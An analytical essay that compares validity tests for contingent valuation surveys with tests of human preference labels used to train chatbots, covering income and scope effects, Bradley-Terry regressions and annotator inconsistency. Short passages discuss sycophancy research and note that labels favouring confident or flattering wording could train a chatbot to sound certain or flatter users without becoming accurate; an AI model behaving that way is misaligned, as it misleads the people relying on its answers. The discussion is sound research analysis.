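A defender of contingent valuation would be only partly right to reply that price, income and scope separate the two accounts better than attitudes do. People who treat the question as a request for a contribution to a good cause will also refuse $1,000 more often than $10, and someone with a high income can express the same level of concern with a larger sum. So a negative coefficient on price and a positive one on income are both compatible with the attitude account, although neither would appear if people reported only the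 strength of their feelings.

A scope test distinguishes the accounts better. A feeling about birds dying in oil may be much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, but people who want the birds to survive should usually pay more to save 200,000.

The payment method may also affect the result. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, an article in the same psychology journal, used the psychologist Schwartz's theory of altruism, in which people help when their personal norms are activated, to test whether answers follow a "contribution model" or a "purchase model". The theory explained stated WTP for environmental quality except when the survey described the payment as a tax. This suggests that answers about a tax are less like donations, which may encourage economists who recommend taxes as the payment method. It doesn't show that those answers are economic values, because dislike of taxes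 could also have disrupted the pattern.

### Three goods in one Dutch survey

If the attitude account is right about some goods, they are probably the ones that people never use. *Validity of CVM related to the type of environmental good* (Wierstra, Geurts and van der Veen, 2001) tested this by applying one survey method to several goods. In April and May 1995, interviewers visited 832 people across the Netherlands, and a computer assigned each person at random to one of three topics.

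The first was a switch of all Dutch farming to organic methods, which would raise food prices. The second was stronger sea dikes to keep flood risk from rising. The third was the protection of Rottumeroog, a small uninhabited island that the sea was expected to swallow within 20 to 30 years. The public isn't allowed to visit Rottumeroog, so almost any value people put on it is a non-use value, meaning that it doesn't depend on using the good. Each respondent answered a yes/no question about a monthly cost, then a second question with a higher cost after a yes or a lower one after a no.

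The researchers first regressed WTP on income, fixed housing costs and household size. These are the results for income, with 95% intervals worked out from the published t-values (the number of standard errors between the coefficient and zero):

| Good | People | Income coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic farming | 205 | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Flood protection | 402 | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
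| Rottumeroog | 225 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |

Income had the expected effect for the two goods that people use and no significant effect for the island. When the researchers added attitudes and used a computer to select the best predictors, income stayed in the models for farming and floods, but the final model for the island contained only attitudes. Wierstra and colleagues called the missing income effect alarming and advised against naively putting such values into a cost-benefit analysis.

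A small sample alone doesn't explain the result. About as many people answered the island questions as the farming questions, and the island's interval excludes income effects as large as the estimates for the other two goods. The comparison is rough because the models assumed different distributions of WTP, but it is much more informative than an insignificant coefficient on its own.

The attitude variables' success is less impressive. The strongest predictor for Rottumeroog was a scale measuring how responsible people thought the government was for protecting the island. Someone who thinks the government must protect it has more or less answered the valuation question already. A coefficient on such a variable shows that people gave similar answers to similar questions, which is worth knowing but has little to do with economic value.

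Flood protection had the strongest income effect, but people's willingness to pay for it responded poorly to scope. On average, they would pay 21.74 guilders a month to prevent the yearly risk of a flood from rising from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 300, and 21.18 guilders to prevent it from rising to 1 in 100, even though the second program avoids almost four times as much additional risk. This is not a clear failure, because some of the other comparisons came out as predicted and fewer than 150 people valued each version. But it suggests that a researcher can't infer sensitivity to scope from a good result on income.

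### Income and the same loaf of bread

Another reply to the island result is that richer people may not value Rottumeroog more than poorer people do. This raises a different objection to the whole approach, which is that the test can't fail if economists can explain away any coefficient on income.

Many economists had assumed that environmental quality is a luxury, meaning that demand for it rises proportionally more than income. Surveys almost always found an income elasticity of willingness to pay (WTP) below one, and McFadden argued in 1994 that this was evidence against the surveys. Flores and Carson (1997), in *The Relationship between the Income Elasticities of Demand and Willingness to Pay*, replied that he had confused the income elasticity of WTP with the income elasticity of demand.

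The income elasticity of demand describes how much more of a good people choose to buy as they get richer. Everyone gets the same amount of a public good such as clean air, so people can't choose their own amount. A survey instead asks rich and poor people what they would pay for the same improvement. In a 1995 draft of the paper, Flores and Carson compare this to bread. A rich person may want to buy proportionately more loaves than a poor person, but that doesn't mean the rich person would pay proportionately more for the same loaf.

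For a small improvement in a single public good, their formula comes to

income elasticity of WTP = (income elasticity of demand / price elasticity) × s

The price elasticity is the percentage by which people would cut their demand for the good if it had a price, that price rose by 1%, and they were compensated for the lost purchasing power. The factor s is people's spending on ordinary goods as a share of a total that also includes the value of the public goods they receive, so it is always less than one.

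Take a luxury with an income elasticity of demand of 1.5, and let s be 0.8. The income elasticity of WTP is 0.6 if the price elasticity is 2, and 2.4 if the price elasticity is 0.5. It is lower in the first case because the good is easier to replace with other things, so extra income adds less to what people would pay for a fixed amount of it. With several public goods that people use together, the income elasticity of WTP can even be negative, although people would choose more of every good as they got richer.

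This is a convincing answer to McFadden. Flores and Carson also note that travel-cost studies, which rely on what people actually do, tend to find elasticities below one, so the low figures are probably not peculiar to surveys.

Flores and Carson show that for any given income elasticity of demand, the income elasticity of willingness to pay could in principle be any number, positive or negative. Since theory permits a negative coefficient on income, a positive one is only weak evidence that a survey is valid. Researchers who report it as evidence of theoretical validity are expecting the good to be normal, and the test is only as good as their reasons for expecting that. Observed behavior could supply better reasons. For example, if the travel costs of visitors to a lake imply an income elasticity of 0.4, a survey of the same visitors should find something similar.

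Later research hasn't removed this difficulty. In *Are there income effects on global willingness to pay for biodiversity conservation?*, Jacobsen and Hanley (2008) collected 145 estimates from 46 contingent valuation studies on six continents. They found that willingness to pay rises with a country's wealth, with an elasticity below one. This is some evidence that the answers are not random, but it compares studies and countries, so people within a single survey might still ignore their incomes.

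A more recent meta-analysis, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, uses 861 pairs of income and WTP from more than 400 studies. It treats the income elasticity as an indicator of how well other goods can replace what nature provides. This is a reasonable use of the formula. Flores and Carson show that, in one standard family of preferences, the elasticity of marginal WTP is one divided by the degree of substitutability, so an elasticity of 0.5 would mean a substitutability of 2. But using the elasticity this way assumes that the survey answers are valid, so the same number can't be used to test them.

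The objection that theory is too loose for survey answers to contradict it is a good one for income, and even better for attitudes and knowledge. It doesn't apply to price or the adding-up test, where theory makes definite predictions.

### Small samples and rough measures of income

An insignificant coefficient may also mean that the survey had little chance of finding the effect. In the earlier regression, stated amounts rise by 30 pence for each extra £1,000 of income, with a standard error of 10 pence. If the true figure is 30 pence, the survey's statistical power is about 85%, meaning that about 85% of surveys of this size will find a significant positive coefficient.

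Power falls when researchers measure income badly. Many surveys ask people to pick an income band, and Wierstra and colleagues used the midpoint of each band. People also forget sources of income or guess what other members of the household earn. If random errors account for a third of the variation in recorded income, the coefficient shrinks by a third on average, to 20 pence, and power drops to about 69%. If the survey also has half as many respondents, power is about 41%, so a survey whose answers do depend on income will fail the test more often than it passes. Errors in measuring any other determinant, such as the correctness of an AI response, have a similar effect.

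Small samples are common. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 120 sets of answers to single yes/no questions, from 51 studies. The average set had 433 respondents, or 71 at each price. In 22% of the comparisons between neighboring prices, support was higher at the higher price. With 71 people at each price, chance alone would produce about that many reversals if true support fell by six or seven percentage points from each price to the next.

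The researchers also repeated 52 tests of whether WTP differed between two versions of a survey in the predicted direction. Some compared different amounts of a good, and others compared larger and smaller health risks or real and hypothetical payments. The share that passed at the 90% confidence level depended heavily on how they calculated average WTP:

| Method | How it treats the answers | Tests passed |
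|---|---|---|
| Logit, excluding negative values | Fits a smooth curve that continues beyond the highest price | 37% |
| Turnbull | Counts each person at the highest price they are known to accept | 60% |
| Adjusted Kriström | Draws straight lines between prices, then continues from the highest price to zero support at the slope of a line fitted to the answers at all prices | 73% |

Every row uses the same answers. The logit estimates have large standard errors because they depend on a guess about how much the most enthusiastic people would pay, while the other two methods smooth out irregular answers and so look more precise. Whitehead and colleagues warn against relying on any one method and say the pass rates are not a verdict on contingent valuation. They then re-examined the 33 tests that the logit estimates had failed, this time assuming that price had the same effect in both versions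 of a survey. Fifteen passed, though in 9 of those the data contradicted the assumption.

### How much a failure should lower confidence

A failure is strong evidence against a survey only if a valid survey would seldom fail in the same way. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the answers measure willingness to pay (WTP) and that they express attitudes unrelated to income. A positive coefficient on attitudes should leave the reader at 50%, since it is expected in both cases. If the coefficient on income is not significantly positive, the reader should think it more likely that the answers express attitudes, because that result would then have a 97.5% chance of occurring.

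How much a reader should adjust their confidence that the answers measure WTP depends on the survey's power and on how sure they are that income matters for this good. The table gives the remaining confidence for the three levels of power calculated above. The last column assumes, for illustration, a one-in-three chance that income has no effect on the good's true value.

| Power to detect an income effect | Confidence if income certainly matters | Confidence if there is a one-in-three chance it doesn't |
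|---|---|---|
| 85% | 13% | 30% |
| 69% | 24% | 35% |
| 41% | 38% | 42% |

A null result from a weak survey should hardly change the reader's mind. A larger sample helps, but if there is a one-in-three chance that the theory is wrong, no sample could bring confidence in the survey below 25%. The Rottumeroog data exclude a large income effect, but there was never a strong reason to expect one for an island that nobody may visit, so the result should probably lower confidence moderately.

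Price is different because support should fall as price rises for any kind of good, as long as people understood the price and expected to pay it. One reversal between neighboring prices means very little. But if several hundred people answer at each price and support is as high at $1,000 as at $10, confidence in the dollar values should fall almost to zero.

A flat response to scope should count against a survey more than a null result on income does, but less than a flat response to price. Theory allows people to be satisfied with the smaller amount, so how much confidence to lose depends on how believable that is and on whether the sample was large enough to show a plausible difference.

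The result of the open-ended oil-spill survey by Desvousges and colleagues is harder to explain because respondents valued the larger program at $48 less than one of its parts. If the two programs had been worth the same to people, chance would produce a gap that large in the wrong direction only about 3 or 4 times in 1,000. The attitude account doesn't predict the gap either, because similar feelings about oil spills should lead to similar payments. Whatever the explanation, the two dollar figures can't both be correct values for the programs the researchers described.

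## What ought to determine a preference label

The firmest predictions about willingness to pay follow from the fact that paying leaves people with less money. Choosing response A over response B involves no price or budget, so the expected signs of the coefficients in a regression on preference labels have to come from somewhere other than consumer theory.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes an assumption behind training on preference labels, that annotators' choices are governed by an unobserved function that takes a conversation and a response and returns a single score. This assumption is stronger than the idea that a label reports a preference. If it is right, the side of the screen on which a response appears can't affect the choice, because position isn't an input to the function. Suppose annotators instead add 0.2 to the score of the response on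 the left. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they would then choose the left-hand one of two equally good responses 55% of the time.

But the function could be almost anything, and could even give its highest scores to false answers. So the assumption supports expecting a coefficient of zero for position, but gives no reason to expect a particular sign for any property of the response itself.

### Instructions, purposes and well-informed people

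The instructions that annotators receive can also help establish what ought to determine their labels. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) asks annotators which of two responses is more helpful, defined as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". It also warns them about unfinished sentences, responses that promise to do a task without doing it, and responses that turn into an invented conversation between a human and an AI. These instructions justify a negative expected sign for each of these faults, but not for factual errors, because each annotator decides whether accuracy makes an answer more useful.

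OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, a model it trained on human preferences, are more specific. In his lecture, Lambert describes them as pages of guidance on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Guidance like this implies a negative sign for factual errors, at least when the other qualities are equal. When the qualities conflict, the expected sign depends on which one the instructions put first. A developer might put helpfulness first when collecting training data and truthfulness first when evaluating the model, so an annotator following each set of instructions in turn would sometimes choose differently between the same two responses.

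Expectations based on instructions can show whether annotators did what the developer asked, but not whether the developer asked for the right thing. Even checking whether annotators followed the instructions is difficult when the key word is vague. If a user has just lost their job, an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" may favor a different response from one who reads it as "emotionally supportive", another reading that Ghafouri and colleagues mention.

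Another source is the purpose of the labels. A developer who wants a chatbot to give correct medical information needs labels that favor correct answers. If the labels favor something else, the developer has good reason not to train on them, even though they may accurately record what annotators preferred. But a company that wants to know which version of a chatbot its customers enjoy needs labels that reflect those customers' tastes, including any liking for bullet points. The same labels could therefore be valid for the company's purpose and invalid for the developer's.

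Finally, one can assume that a well-informed person wants true and useful answers. Like the economists' assumption that environmental quality is a normal good, this is a plausible claim about people rather than a matter of logic. It is very plausible when people will act on the answer, as with the dose of a medicine, but it barely applies to a bedtime story. Lambert and colleagues also mention the economist Hirschman's argument that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone might enjoy flattery and wish they didn't. A quick choice between two responses probably records what the person enjoys, while the assumption about well-informed people is closer to what they wish they preferred.

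The assumption also applies only to someone who knows which answer is true. Annotators often don't. Lambert told his annotators to do some light research or skip the task if they were unfamiliar with the topic. If correctness has no effect on the labels, the regression can't show whether annotators didn't care about errors or didn't notice them.

### Four groups of determinants

With these sources, the candidates for a regression fall into four groups:

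| Group | Examples | Expected sign | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should raise the chance of being preferred | Correctness, completing the task | Positive | Most purposes, many instructions, and what well-informed people want |
| Should have no effect | Position on the screen | Zero | The idea that a label reports a preference between two responses |
| Depends on context | Agreement with the user, length, refusal | Positive in some conversations and negative in others | What the user asked, and whether the user is right |
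| No expectation | Matters of taste, such as the style of a poem | None | Nothing |

Length is a good example of a feature whose sign depends on context. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the same text should get a different score depending on whether the user wanted a summary or an expansion. A researcher who knows what the user wanted can predict the sign for each type of request, but not for a mixture of the two.

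Mixing contexts can be misleading. Suppose annotators choose the response that agrees with the user 80% of the time when the user is right and 20% of the time when the user is wrong, which seems sensible. The agreeing response then wins 62% of the time if users are right in seven conversations out of ten, and 38% of the time if users are right in three out of ten. The annotators behave identically in both datasets, but agreement has a positive effect in the first and a negative effect in the second.

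The expected sign for refusal depends on how harmful the request is, and people disagree about that. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to use their own values to rate the harm of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. The anchors were a question about the weather in Seattle (0) and a question about how to traffic children across borders (100). Annotators should prefer an answer to the first and a refusal of the second. Li and colleagues chose most of their requests to fall between these extremes, and ratings differed most for requests of intermediate to high harm. A developer can set an expected sign for those requests by adopting a policy on what to refuse, but the regression then tests whether annotators follow the policy.

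When a preference is a matter of taste, a regression can't test whether the labels are valid. In his lecture, Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. A regression on thousands of such choices might show that readers like rhyme, but that wouldn't count for or against the validity of the labels.

### Long answers, confident answers and praise

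The groups are harder to apply when a feature of style is correlated with a feature that matters. Suppose a difficult physics question takes six steps to explain properly, and annotators prefer the long response because it contains all six. If the regression leaves out completeness, length will act as a proxy for it and should have a positive coefficient. If the regression includes a good measure of completeness, the coefficient on length reflects only the extra words and should be zero or negative, because reading takes time. The expected sign for length therefore depends on the other variables in the regression as well as on the question.

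A correct answer is usually better when it is stated confidently. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is more useful than "it may be Canberra, but I'm not sure". Confidence makes a wrong answer worse, because the user is less likely to check it. So confident wording should have a positive effect on the preference label when the answer is correct and a negative effect when it is incorrect.

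This prediction applies to annotators who know the capital of Australia. Those who don't might use confidence as a clue, which is reasonable if confident answers have usually been right in their experience. But their labels would still be bad training data, because they would favor confident wording even on wrong answers, and a chatbot trained on them could learn to sound certain without becoming more accurate.

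Praise for a good essay is accurate, so a researcher who worries about flattery and expects a negative coefficient on all praise would fault annotators for preferring the accurate response. The better prediction is that praise makes a response more likely to be preferred when the essay deserves it and less likely when it doesn't. Testing this requires someone to judge the essay, and errors in that judgment will shrink the estimated effect, just as errors in recorded income do.

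### Writing down the sign first

Almost any coefficient is easy to explain once it is known. If length has a positive effect, people like thorough answers. If the effect is negative, they like concise ones, and if there is none, they don't mind either way. People can prefer anything, so "people simply like it" is hard to refute and can't be evidence that the labels are valid. Researchers therefore have to write down the expected sign and the conditions under which it applies before they see the results, as with willingness to pay.

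Ghafouri and colleagues provide a useful example in their reanalysis of the PluriHarms ratings. They picked seven pairs of similar requests and gave a reason for expecting either equal ratings or a higher rating for one of the two. The reasons included the vulnerability of the target, the amount of graphic detail, and whether the user mentioned wanting to avoid harm. These are the average ratings:

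| Topic | Difference between the requests | Expected to be more harmful | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | Wording | Neither | 79.6 and 64.7 |
| Finding weaknesses in software | Wording | Neither | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Senior executives or the CEO | Neither | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Gaining children's trust online | Under 12 or aged 14 to 16 | Under 12 | 85.9 and 79.5 |
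| Records at a named school | Grades or personal details | Personal details | 28.4 and 51.1 |
| Story about cruelty to a cat | Milder or more graphic | More graphic | 68.2 and 74.2 |
| Objects used for self-injury | With or without a stated safety reason | Without | 63.1 and 68.4 |

Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize the individuals whose ratings went wrong, including one who rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0. But the average ratings do fairly well on a test of theoretical validity. All four predicted differences have the expected sign, and two of the three pairs that should have received equal ratings have almost equal averages.

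The reactor pair is the exception. The first request asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity" and the second how to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like something an engineer would want, so one could argue that the requests aren't equivalent. But I find it hard to imagine a request that couldn't be defended this way once the ratings were known.

A fairer test would be to write new pairs with the same contrast and predict the ratings in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher chose the expected directions, and that independent validation would make them more convincing.

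### A discovery or an error

There is a case for believing a coefficient that has an unexpected sign. Developers collect labels because they don't know what people want, and if they discard every label that contradicts their expectations, they will learn only what they expected. Expectations can also be wrong, as economists found when they worked out that a low income elasticity of willingness to pay was compatible with environmental quality being a luxury good.

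Li and colleagues lean towards this view. In their regression, features of the requests together explained 27% of the variation in harm ratings. Child harm and self-harm raised the ratings, as one would expect, but psychological harm and social harm had negative coefficients. They conclude that people give more weight to immediate, physical dangers than to psychological or abstract ones.

This could be a discovery about how people judge harm or a measurement problem. AI models supplied the features, and a request about self-harm presumably involves psychological harm too, so the regression divides one effect between two overlapping variables. It is too early to conclude that people find a request less harmful because it might damage someone's mental health.

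The case for treating a surprise as an error is that annotators are likely to make errors. They may be in a hurry, know little about the topic, or judge by whatever is easiest to see. A regression can't distinguish a preference for long answers from a habit of assuming that long answers are better.

Further questions can sometimes distinguish a factual mistake from a preference. If annotators chose a false answer, a researcher can point out the mistake and ask again. Those who switch were wrong about the facts, while those who keep their choice seem to prefer the false answer, though a developer may still have good reasons not to train on that preference. This approach works well for correctness and for undeserved praise. It is barely needed for position, because it is hard to think of a reason to prefer a response for being on the left.

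### Labels that express no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a label may reflect neither preference nor error, because some annotators have no preference to report. They start from the political scientist Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little connection with their earlier answers. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, and distinguish them from preferences that people construct on the spot and from mistakes in the task.

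Of the 136 inconsistent pairs of scores in PRISM, 44 were for an identical exchange with the same chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for treasure hunters to find) at 89 and 15. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

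The inconsistency is real, but the classification is less certain. Ghafouri and colleagues treat it as support for their categories that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes. But this result was close to guaranteed, because one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content. They also examined only inconsistent scores, so the 25 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

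Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence that this matters in practice comes from PluriHarms. They measured how much each annotator's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, compared with random sets of that annotator's ratings. The half of annotators with less variation by this measure rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each request was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority classification for 18.6% of requests.

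The 18.6% figure may be too high. According to the appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the classification of 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The figure seems to be the sum of the two, in which case filtering alone changed about 11%.

A bigger problem is that the measure of inconsistency doesn't account for differences in severity. Li and colleagues built their dataset to include milder and more severe requests, so ratings within a theme ought to vary. Yet someone who rates five requests about self-harm 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 looks less consistent than someone who rates them all 80, even though the first person may have read them more carefully. This could also explain why the "inconsistent" annotators seemed more permissive, since they would have given the milder requests lower ratings. The filter may therefore have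 removed some of the better annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some labels are meaningful, since clear differences in quality between responses probably do elicit stable preferences. They also accept that choosing between two actual responses can be easier than answering an abstract question. Their own evidence comes from scores for one item at a time, and in PluriHarms the items are requests rather than responses. Chaudhari and colleagues also suggest that comparisons are easier than ratings, because the other response provides a baseline. So the argument that labels can be meaningless is strongest for contested topics such as harm and politics, and weakest for a choice between a good response and an obviously bad one. For factual errors, its strength depends on whether annotators notice them.

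They also accept that an inconsistent annotator may have a weak preference. Someone who chooses A over B three times out of four may slightly prefer A, which the Bradley-Terry formula would represent as a lead of about 1.1 points. But a person with no opinion who picks at random will choose A half the time, as will a person who has considered both responses and finds them equally good. The difference between these two people hardly matters for training on that one pair. It matters more if people without opinions respond to the wording or order of the responses, because their choices then push the reward model in a particular direction.

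Random choices can be hard to detect in a regression. Suppose a fifth of the labels are coin tosses, and annotators choose the correct response in 90% of the other comparisons. The correct response still wins 82% of all comparisons, so the coefficient on correctness has the expected sign. Coin tosses also pass any test where the expected coefficient is zero, since they don't depend on position or anything else. A zero coefficient on position is therefore reassuring only if correctness has a clear effect in the same data.

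## Setting up the regression for preference labels

A regression on preference labels keeps the assumption that an unobserved score governs each choice, and adds that the score depends on features of the response:

u = β·x + ε

Here x is a list of features, such as correctness and length, and β is a list of weights. The expression β·x means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The error, ε, covers everything else that affects the score. The annotator prefers response A to response B if A's score is higher, which means that

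β·(x_A − x_B) + (ε_A − ε_B) > 0

Only differences between the two responses' features can affect the choice. If both responses are 200 words long, length can't affect it, however much the annotator likes long answers.

To turn this into a probability, the researcher has to assume something about the errors. If they follow the normal bell curve, the result is a probit model. The more common assumption is that they follow the extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, as Carson and Hanemann note for yes/no surveys, and so

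Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(x_A − x_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features as the score. A reward model computes its score directly from the text, so it has no coefficient on correctness whose sign a researcher could compare with the expected one.

The error could have several sources. Hanemann, in *Some Issues in Continuous- and Discrete-Response Contingent Valuation Studies*, lists measurement error, things the respondent knows and the researcher doesn't, and differences in taste between people. He also suspects that people often don't know their own preferences until they make an actual choice. All of these seem at least as likely when someone compares two chatbot answers, and the formula can't separate them.

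The size of the error sets the scale of the weights. If tired annotators make the errors twice as spread out, every weight halves, even though the annotators care about the same things as before. *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data* (Hanemann and Kanninen, 1996) gives an equivalent result for yes/no surveys, where the coefficient on price is one divided by the standard deviation of willingness to pay. A weight of 0.8 on correctness in one dataset and 0.4 in another may therefore reflect noisier labels in the second. The ratio of two weights from the same dataset doesn't depend on this scale.

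### How researchers have coded the features

Two papers fit this model to people's choices, both to describe which features people prefer rather than to test the validity of the choices. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features. Each feature difference is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if there is no difference. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou et al., 2024) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to two models at once and pick the better one. It uses GPT-4-Turbo to rate each response from 0 to 3 on most of 29 properties, then converts the ratings to the same three values. It fits a separate regression for each type of request, usually to 400 pairs.

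The three-value coding makes the weights easy to read. If a feature has a weight of 0.24, a response with more of it is preferred 56% of the time when everything else is equal. But the coding ignores the size of the difference, so a slightly more assertive response can count the same as a much more assertive one. We therefore can't use these weights to tell how much extra assertiveness would make up for an error.

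Both groups also used a Bayesian version of the regression, which starts by assuming that every weight is probably close to zero and moves the estimates away from zero only as far as the data justify. This is sensible with many features and few labels, but it can distort comparisons between weights. Suppose there are 360 pairs, and the true weights are 0.8 for being correct and 0.5 for being longer. One response is longer in nearly every pair, but only a fifth of the pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer. With the prior that Li and colleagues chose, a rough calculation gives typical estimates of about 0.3 for correctness and 0.4 for length. Length would appear to matter more only because the data contain less evidence about correctness.

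### Ratings instead of choices

Some datasets contain ratings rather than choices. In PRISM, people score up to four models' answers to the same opening message. For these scores, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a regression of the form

rating = α_c + β·x + model effect + position effect + error

The term α_c is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each conversation. Including it is equivalent to subtracting the conversation's average from each rating and feature. If each conversation has only two responses, the regression relates the difference between their ratings to the difference between their features, so it closely resembles the regression on choices.

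Suppose one person scores two answers at 80 and 60, and another person scores the same answers at 50 and 30. Without the fixed effect, a researcher might conclude that something about the first conversation produced better answers. With it, both people's scores show only that the first answer is worth 20 points more than the second. The fixed effect removes anything that the responses in a conversation share, including how generous the person is, their mood, the topic and how hard the question was.

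The fixed effect doesn't remove differences in how widely people spread their scores. Someone who uses the whole scale has more influence on the coefficients than someone who stays between 60 and 70. One remedy is to divide each person's scores by their own standard deviation, which Chen and colleagues did as a check. The fixed effect also doesn't account for a feature mattering more in some conversations than in others. For example, if people want long answers to long questions, the researcher has to add a term that multiplies answer length by question length.

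Ratings contain more information than choices because they show how much better one response is than another. To use this information, the regression assumes that the step from 20 to 40 means the same as the step from 70 to 90. A researcher who doubts this can convert the ratings into choices, but then a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of 50.

### Ties, position and the model that wrote the response

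The basic formula has no place for ties. Li and colleagues left out pairs that voters had called a tie or both bad, which is the simplest solution. Another is to assume that people declare a tie when the two scores are within some distance τ of each other. The chance of choosing A is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(β·(x_A − x_B) − τ)))

The chance of choosing B has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. If τ is 0.5, two equally good responses tie about 24% of the time. More thresholds can be added to distinguish "slightly better" from "much better".

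If this model is right, dropping the ties makes every weight look larger. With τ at 0.5, a true weight of 0.8 looks like 0.99 and a true weight of 0.4 looks like 0.50. The ratio between them hardly changes, which is reassuring. But a tie between a correct and an incorrect answer is some of the best evidence that an annotator missed the error or didn't care about it, so a researcher testing validity should at least count such ties.

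A researcher can test whether position affects choices by calling the left-hand response A and adding a constant to the weighted sum. The constant should be zero. The regressions by Sharma and colleagues and Li and colleagues have no constant, so they don't test this. Many datasets don't allow the test because the developer kept only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, with no record of which was on the left. If the developer randomized the order, leaving position out should have little effect on the other estimates.

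Deciding whether to include an effect for the chatbot that wrote each response is harder. Suppose one chatbot is more accurate than the others and also wordier. If people prefer it for its accuracy, and the researcher measures accuracy poorly, the coefficient on length will include some of the effect of accuracy. A separate constant for each chatbot solves this by removing the average advantage of its responses. The coefficients then depend on whether people are more likely to prefer a chatbot's response to the others in the conversation when it is longer or more accurate than that chatbot's usual responses.

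But people who consistently choose the more accurate chatbot are doing what theory predicts, and the model constants also remove this evidence. It therefore makes sense to run the regression with and without the constants. If correctness has a clear effect without them and none with them, people may be rewarding accuracy or something else that the accurate chatbots have in common.

### Many labels from few people

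The usual standard errors are correct only if the labels are independent, and they aren't if some annotators provide hundreds of labels each. An annotator who loves bullet points will favor them every time, so their hundredth label adds little information to the first 99.

Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each annotator's labels as a group that may deviate from the overall pattern together. A common approximation is that clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate by

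1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of labels per annotator and ρ measures how similar one annotator's deviations are to each other. If 100 people provide 100 labels each and ρ is only 0.02, the variance almost triples. The 10,000 labels are then worth about 3,400 independent ones, and the correct standard errors are 73% larger than the usual ones. The coefficients themselves don't change.

Chen and colleagues clustered their standard errors by participant. Li and colleagues treated all the voters as a single judge. This is fine for describing the average vote, but it can't show whether a result depends on a few very active people.

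### Why annotator traits cancel

In a contingent valuation survey, a researcher can ask whether older people say they would pay more. The equivalent question about preference labels makes no sense, because nobody can say whether older people prefer A more without saying what A is. Suppose a trait z, such as expertise, adds an amount δz to the score an annotator gives any response. The difference between the two scores is

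(β·x_A + δz) − (β·x_B + δz) = β·(x_A − x_B)

and the trait has gone. It also disappears from the regression on ratings, where the conversation's fixed effect absorbs it.

A trait can affect the choice only by changing how much a feature matters. The researcher replaces β with β + Γz, where Γ says how much each weight changes with the trait, and the choice then depends on

β·(x_A − x_B) + z × Γ·(x_A − x_B)

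A trait of the annotator, such as expertise, enters the regression multiplied by each feature difference. Suppose the weight on correctness is 0.6 for non-experts, and expertise adds 0.5. Non-experts then choose the correct answer 65% of the time and experts 75%, if the responses are otherwise alike. So theory can't predict a sign for expertise alone, but it can predict that expertise raises the weight on correctness.

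Experts may also be more careful, and the smaller errors that result would raise all of their weights in the same proportion, including the weight on length. A larger weight on correctness is therefore convincing evidence that experts care more about it, or recognize it better, only if their other weights haven't grown as much.

### Why income cancels too

Income can disappear from a yes/no valuation question for the same reason. Hanemann (1984) examined how to formulate logit models of these answers so that they are consistent with people choosing what is best for them. Suppose well-being rises in a straight line with income y. Without the improvement, the respondent's well-being is α₀ + βy + ε₀. With the improvement, at price t, it is α₁ + β(y − t) + ε₁. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

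α − βt + η

where α is α₁ − α₀ and η is ε₁ − ε₀. The respondent has the same income whichever way they vote, so βy cancels just as δz did. In this model, a rich person and a poor person are equally likely to vote yes, and the income elasticity of willingness to pay is zero.

Income returns if well-being depends on its logarithm instead. The difference becomes

α + β ln(1 − t/y)

which depends on the price as a share of income. With α at 0.5 and β at 200, someone with an income of $20,000 votes yes to a price of $100 about 38% of the time, and someone with an income of $100,000 does so about 57% of the time. When the price is a small part of income, the second term is close to −(β/y)t. Income therefore works by changing the weight on price, exactly as expertise can change the weight on correctness.

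The logarithmic model fixes the elasticity at one. Hanemann and Kanninen put the elasticity at approximately 1 − λ in the wider family of formulas that contains both the linear model (λ = 1) and the logarithmic model (λ = 0). An elasticity of 0.3 would correspond to a λ of about 0.7.

Attitudes don't cancel in these surveys because the improvement is a feature that only one option has. Its weight is α, so making α depend on an attitude changes the weight on that feature. Many researchers also make α depend on income. This treats income as a sign of what people like rather than as the money they have left to spend, which is another reason not to read too much into income's coefficient.

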